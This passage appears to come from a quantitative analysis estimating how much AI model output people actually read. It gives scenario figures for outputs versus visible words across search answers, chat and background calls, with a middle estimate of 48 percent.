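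In all three cases, people read at least part of the result of most human instructions. The share falls to 48% if search engines show 10 billion AI answers a day and every other input takes its low value. Without searches, it is about 70% or more whatever values the other inputs take.

In all three cases, people read a smaller share of words than of outputs, but this can also reverse. If the chat reading rates take their high values and everything else stays low, people read 23% of outputs and 32% of visible words, because chat answers are long and most of the unread outputs are short.

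It is unclear from the inputs whether people read at least part of most outputs. The middle estimate is 48%, and any one of several changes to the inputs would raise it above half, including more people waiting for the output of companies' software, fewer background calls or slightly more attentive chat users.
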